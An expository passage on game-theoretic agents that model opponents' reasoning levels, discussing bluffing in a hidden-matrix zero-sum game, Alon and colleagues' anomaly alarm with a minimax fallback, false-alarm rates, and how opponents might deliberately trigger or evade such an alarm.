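In the second game, one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column at the same time. One payoff matrix, drawn at random from two, applies to all 12 rounds. In the case relevant here, the row player knows which matrix applies and the column player doesn't. Neither sees any payoffs until the end. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player loses whatever the row player wins.

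| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Matrix 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Matrix 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Matrix 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A level −1 row player treats the three columns as equally likely. In matrix 1, the top row is worth 2 on average and the bottom row 2/3, so the row player plays the top row. In matrix 2, it plays the bottom row. A level 0 column player can infer the matrix from the row played and choose the column where it loses nothing.

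A level 1 row player bluffs. When the first matrix is in play, it opens with the bottom row, so the column player infers the second matrix, plays left and loses 4. The gap between the two players' rewards averages 7 points. A level 2 column player sees through the bluff and plays right while the row player is still on the bottom row, winning 2. The row player can't model an opponent that reasons this deeply, so it attributes the strange choices to chance and keeps losing.

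Alon and colleagues gave this row player the alarm. The payoffs are hidden, so it can use only the first test. That test still sets off the alarm, because a level 0 column player would hardly ever play the right column. In matrix 1 the worst result is 0 in the top row and −2 in the bottom row, so minimax selects the top row. The column player's best reply is then the middle column, and both players get 0.

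So in this game the alarm rescues a player that was trying to deceive. It would be less help to a level 0 column player fooled by the bluff, because that player doesn't know the matrix. The payoffs imply that such a player can at best limit its average loss to 2 per round, for example by playing right, which is still better than losing 4.

### False alarms

A random sender can also fail the tests. At any one check, its total falls outside the permitted range about 20% of the time if ω is 0.1, and about 60% of the time if ω is 0.3. The receiver checks after every round and never reconsiders a type it has ruled out, so the errors accumulate. In the simulations, the probability of a false alarm during the game was below one half when δ and ω were both 0.1, and close to 1 at the strictest settings. Even with lenient tests, the receiver's average from a random sender fell from 0.5 to about 0.4.

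Whether the alarm is worth having therefore depends on how common deceivers are. With the alarm, the receiver's best results in the simulations were 0.4 per round from random senders and 0.2 from deceivers with the low threshold. Suppose, generously, that one setting achieved both. Without the alarm, the receiver would get 0.5 and 0.1. The alarm would add 0.1 per round with a deceiver and lose 0.1 with a random sender, so it is worthwhile only if more than half the senders are deceivers. If it kept some deceivers from playing, it could be worthwhile at other proportions, but the senders in these simulations could not opt out.

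The receiver can use its models of known types to reduce false alarms, but it can't tune the tests to catch more deceivers because it has no model of a deceiver to test them on. Alon and colleagues found that no single setting was best against all three kinds of sender.

Harmless behaviour can set off the alarm in other ways. An opponent may be more erratic than the agent expects, or the agent may have the wrong prior. A level 1 agent assumes everybody is at level 0, so even a simpler opponent can look anomalous. An unusually generous opponent can also look anomalous because the reward test has both an upper and a lower limit. The agent could remove the upper limit. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well each type fits, so that a small mismatch wouldn't end all cooperation.

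They compare an oversensitive alarm to paranoia. Reasoning more deeply does not reliably fix this, because it can produce the same symptom. Alon, summarising the research programme in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, reports that deep reasoners see through bluffs but also tend to read intentions into random or harmless behaviour.

### How this differs from awareness growth

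An agent with the alarm doesn't change its list of hypotheses, so unlike an open-minded agent, it doesn't have to set a prior for each new one. Like Halpern and Piermont's shadow propositions, the alarm allows for something the agent can't name, but nobody can supply the name. The tests measure only what the opponent does and what the agent earns, so a story about lawsuits or diggers doesn't affect them.

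The alarm also lets Alice plan for the history she couldn't conceive of. Before setting off, she could have decided what to do after any move her model couldn't explain. An updateless agent can include such a plan in its policy without revising its prior. But it has no probabilities for whatever might set off the alarm, so it can't choose the plan by expected payoff.

The reward test can sometimes help against silence, which gives most other defences no evidence to examine. The patron who has never heard of hygiene grades, and eats only at restaurants that don't post one, expects each meal to be worth 7/4. If only the best restaurants post their grades, his meals are actually worth 4/3 on average. After a dozen meals he expects a total of 21, and if ω is 0.1, a total below about 17 would fail the test. His actual total will average 16, so he will probably notice that something is wrong.

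He won't know what it is, though, so he might pay less everywhere or eat at home, whereas a patron who learns about grades can go to a restaurant that posts a good one. The test also requires repeated results that he can observe, so it can't help someone who buys a single insurance policy and may never have a loss.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

Alon and colleagues let the deceiver know exactly how the alarm works. They accept that a deeper opponent can predict when it will go off and take "tailored offensive measures", but they don't analyse these measures. Their own senders sometimes set off the alarm deliberately. In the 2024 version, they describe a sender that varies its offers until it has used up the ones it finds worthwhile, then triggers the alarm to end the game. The sender gets nothing afterwards, so its only gain is avoiding offers it doesn't want to make.

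An opponent has a much stronger reason to trigger the alarm if it prefers the fallback to the agent's usual policy. None of the simulations includes such an opponent, but the game of Chicken illustrates the danger. If Alice always dares and knows only of normal drivers, she assigns zero probability to her opponent daring, so a single dare triggers her alarm. If her fallback is to avoid the worst result, she then swerves, so a normal driver who predicts this will dare. This makes her easier to exploit than an open-minded Alice, who would still dare if she estimated that 5% of drivers were crazy.

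If Alice's fallback is to retaliate, she dares and crashes into every crazy driver, just as a closed-minded Alice would. She could instead dare back 11% of the time. This deters a normal driver whose payoffs mirror hers, and she loses about 2 on average against anyone who dares anyway. She can choose this fallback without a hypothesis about why anyone other than a normal driver would dare.

Falling back to minimax is safer in a zero-sum game. An opponent that triggers the fallback can stop the agent from winning more, but can't push the agent's result below what minimax guarantees.

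A counterparty might also want to avoid setting off the alarm. To do so, it has to look typical of only one type on the agent's list, so each type the agent adds gives it another possible disguise. Suppose someone persuades the receiver that some senders always offer 0.1, whatever the receiver does. A level 1 sender can then offer 0.1 in every round and pass both tests, and the receiver, who believes that refusing is useless, accepts every offer. So the alarm protects an agent from invented hypotheses only if the agent keeps them out of the model that the alarm uses.
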